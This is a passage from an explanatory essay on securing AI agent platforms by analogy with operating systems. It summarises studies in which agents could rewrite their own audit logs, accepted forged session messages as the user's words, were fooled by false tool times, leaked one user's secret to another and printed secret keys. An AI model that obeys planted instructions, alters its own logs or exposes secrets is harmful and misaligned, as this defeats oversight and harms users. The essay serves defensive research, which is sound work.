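Making proofs easier to maintain could matter more than making them easier to write in the first place. Tweag (2026), a software consultancy, calls proof maintenance one of the biggest costs, because a small change to a program can require changes to many proofs. HongMeng's engineers gave up on a complete proof partly because they couldn't update it as fast as the kernel changed. AI may remove that obstacle, but the blog article *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that people may still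 not adopt verified code. Proving a system correct also doesn't give it the applications it lacks.

### Connectors, skills and the cost of leaving

On agent platforms, connectors and skills play the part that drivers and applications played on desktops. Most connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for linking models to tools and data. Li and colleagues compare connectors to drivers, and Lin and colleagues compare the protocol to the standard slots that link cards to a PC. A skill is a set of written instructions for a job, sometimes with programs attached. Pirch and colleagues report that online marketplaces offer more than a million skills.

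These tie customers down less than Windows programs or Linux drivers did. A connector can work with any platform that supports MCP, and all five agents Li and colleagues surveyed support MCP connectors at least in part. Skills are mostly text, so one product's model can usually follow instructions written for another product, although it may choose different tools. Customers may also be able to change the model and keep the platform. For their tests, Li and colleagues ran the command-line agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on a single OpenAI model, using a small program to relay the requests. Vendors may not support this, but the tests show that it is not technically difficult.

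Users can also move to a new agent platform quickly. OpenClaw's code first appeared in November 2025, and within five months it was the sixth most-starred project on the code-hosting site GitHub. Stars measure interest better than use, because people can star a project without using it, but no desktop operating system became popular that fast.

A shared protocol can create a different kind of lock-in, because every vendor has to follow its design. If a connector returns text without recording where each part came from, a platform such as FIDES may have to treat the whole result as untrusted. In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) complain that existing security components label the origin of data in incompatible ways, and they call for a standard comparable to POSIX. Adding such a standard later would mean changing many connectors. AI can probably rewrite a connector much more easily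 than a disk driver, but companies would still have to test and approve the new version.

### Permitted actions that do harm

An operating system can define exactly which memory accesses are forbidden, and the processor blocks them regardless of the program's purpose, but nobody can write an equally exact rule for "do what the user meant".

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that fetches data, has a model summarise it, writes the result to a document and uploads it. Each step may be allowed, but the sequence could be either the report the user wanted or a theft of confidential data. Checking one step at a time can't distinguish the two.

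Operating systems have this gap too. The kernel won't stop an email program from attaching the wrong file. But a developer decided in advance what the email program does, while a sentence in a document can change what an agent does halfway through a task. This is a large difference, but still one of degree. Some rules for agents can also be exact, such as CaMeL's limit on who may receive a file, because software can check a recipient without knowing what the user intended.

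Recovery is harder for agents as well. A microkernel system can restart a crashed driver, and Figma automatically replaces unhealthy sandboxes. But the abstract of a talk by a Figma engineer describes repeating a tool's external effects as "a fundamentally different problem". If an agent crashes just after paying the plumber, it may pay the plumber again when the task restarts.

### Five problems without an operating-system counterpart

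Li and colleagues identify five problems that no operating-system defence solves as it stands:

1. **The agent writes its own audit log.** A kernel can keep records that ordinary programs can't alter. With permission checks off, Claude Code and Codex CLI could both rewrite their own transcripts.
2. **A resumed session trusts what it loads.** The researchers added a forged message to saved sessions. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI each loaded it as the user's own words in eight runs out of eight.
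3. **The agent has no trusted clock.** A false date in a note had no effect in 30 runs, because the agents checked the computer's clock. A false time returned by a tool deceived them in all 15 runs.
4. **Errors arrive as text.** An operating system reports a failure as a code. An agent receives sentences, which may include an attacker's instructions.
5. **Tokens are also money.** Ordinary limits on processor time and memory don't cover a resource that runs up a bill, and the agents had no token limit of their own.

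Some of these problems are easier to fix than others. A platform could keep the log under a separate account, verify saved sessions before loading them, supply the time itself and cap spending. Li and colleagues accept that operating-system defences would work once platforms restored the missing conditions. Error messages are the hardest to fix. A platform can replace the messages for common failures with fixed codes, but an agent repairing a program often needs to read the full message, which an attacker may have written.

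### Reusing operating-system defences

Pirch and colleagues think platforms can use many existing defences. Sandboxes and network filters need little change. Keeping memory and permissions separate needs some adapting, for instance by showing each tool only the part of the conversation it needs. Processors can also mark memory as data and refuse to execute it, but this defence has no reliable equivalent for models because they can't reliably separate data from instructions.

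The researchers tried 16 attacks on four open-source agents to see what current products lack. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of three attempts, and left out attacks that didn't apply to a product.

| Agent | Approach | Successful attacks | Successful attacks that a sandbox should stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 of 16 | 5 of 5 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a protective container | 11 of 16 | 1 of 5 |
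| IronClaw | Security first | 7 of 12 | 1 of 5 |
| Nanobot, sandbox switched on | Small core | 7 of 15 | 0 of 5 |

The last column is good evidence that sandboxes carry over from operating systems to AI agents. But all four agents revealed one user's secret to another and sent messages to people who hadn't contacted them. Preventing that requires further limits inside the sandbox.

Like a microkernel, Nanobot has a small core loop, with fewer than 6,000 lines of code, and most other functions are separate tools. Pirch and colleagues note that moving functions out of the core improves security only if those functions then run with fewer privileges. If the tools keep full privileges, the small core is easier to read but doesn't limit the damage from an attack on one of them.

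### A new layer beneath the agent

Zhao and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese technology company Tencent, propose AgenticOS, which would replace an operating system's general functions with ones specific to each agent's task. Before starting, an agent would declare what it will read, where it will write and which services it will contact. AgenticOS would then build an environment with only the functions needed for the declared work. For the budget task, the agent might be able to read one file and send one message to Bob, but have no general way to open files or connections. Separate software would hold the passwords.

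The AgenticOS paper acknowledges several limits. No method can determine in every case whether a program will do what its declaration states, so the system would have to restrict the programming language and reject code it can't analyse. Calls would be slower, existing Unix programs wouldn't run unchanged, and a complete proof remains difficult. The slower calls would hardly matter, because the model itself takes seconds to respond. The incompatibility with Unix programs is more serious, because the same problem held back earlier systems. AgenticOS is also only a design, so nobody has measured how many tasks it can handle.

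AgentKernel would keep existing agent software and connect to it through three adapters, for models, tools and storage. It would check who an agent is, what text reaches the model, what the agent remembers and what its tools do. Before a tool runs, AgentKernel would work out what the tool may do and have Linux block everything else. When one agent starts another, a further rule applies:

**new agent's rights ⊆ first agent's rights**

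A new agent can have no more rights than the agent that created it. The coding agents that Li and colleagues tested already satisfy this rule by giving helper agents the same rights they have, so somebody would still have to decide which rights to remove.

Zou and colleagues argue that security doesn't have to make agents less useful. They call security "a capability multiplier", because an owner who knows an agent can't exceed its limits can safely give it more tools. The Codex sandbox partly supports this argument, since it lets most actions run without approval. But Zou and colleagues haven't yet measured AgentKernel's speed or its resistance to attack under realistic conditions.

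The greater weakness is the trusted computing base. Microkernel designers wanted it small enough to verify, whereas AgentKernel's is large and includes language models that judge incoming text and proposed actions. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave open who would write the policies. The protection also fails if the agent can reach its tools another way, such as by using a password left on the machine.

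### Better-trained models

If models reliably ignored planted instructions, agents would need much less of this machinery. Some of the evidence for that view comes from Pirch and colleagues, who favour enforced boundaries. When they switched OpenClaw from Qwen3.5 to GPT-5.5, successful attacks fell from 16 to five. This is a large drop, although they conclude that the choice of model makes little difference to a substantial part of the attacks. Five is probably too low, because to save money they didn't adapt the attacks on OpenClaw to the stronger model. IronClaw's total fell only from seven to six.

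Models sometimes also make up for missing protections. Li and colleagues tested whether an agent would overwrite a change that someone else had just made to a file. Most of the platforms' file-writing tools didn't check for such changes, but the model preserved the change in all 99 valid runs. A capable model may also detect that a permitted action is wrong, which a fixed rule can't do.

A model's good behaviour can depend on the surrounding software, however. When Li and colleagues asked the same model to read a secret key, it printed the key in all five runs in Codex CLI and in four of five in Claude Code, but hid it every time in Gemini CLI. The products probably gave it different instructions and tools. Training only lowers the chance of a harmful action, so a sandbox that limits the damage and adds little overhead is worth having even with an excellent model. As models improve, it becomes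 harder to justify a design that makes agents fail many ordinary tasks, unless a single failure would do serious harm.

### A small sample and a counterexample

The history of microkernels offers few cases, and they aren't independent. IBM's Workplace OS and the GNU Hurd both started from Mach, and both faced rivals that already had programs and developers. There are many possible causes, and several explain the history about equally well.

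Smartphones count against the broader pattern. Android and iOS isolate apps more strictly than desktop systems did when these phones appeared, and apps must ask permission to use features such as the camera. Customers choose their own apps, and no safety regulator required the isolation, yet phones running these systems reached billions of people. Their success contradicts the claim that ordinary buyers won't accept a stricter platform. It doesn't change the record on kernel structure, because neither system's main kernel is a microkernel.

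Timing probably explains the difference. Developers wrote apps for the phones' rules from the start, so the isolation didn't break many existing programs. This explanation comes after the fact, and it is unclear how it applies to agents. Agent platforms are only a few years old, but many of the million skills already available are written for agents that can use whatever their owners can.
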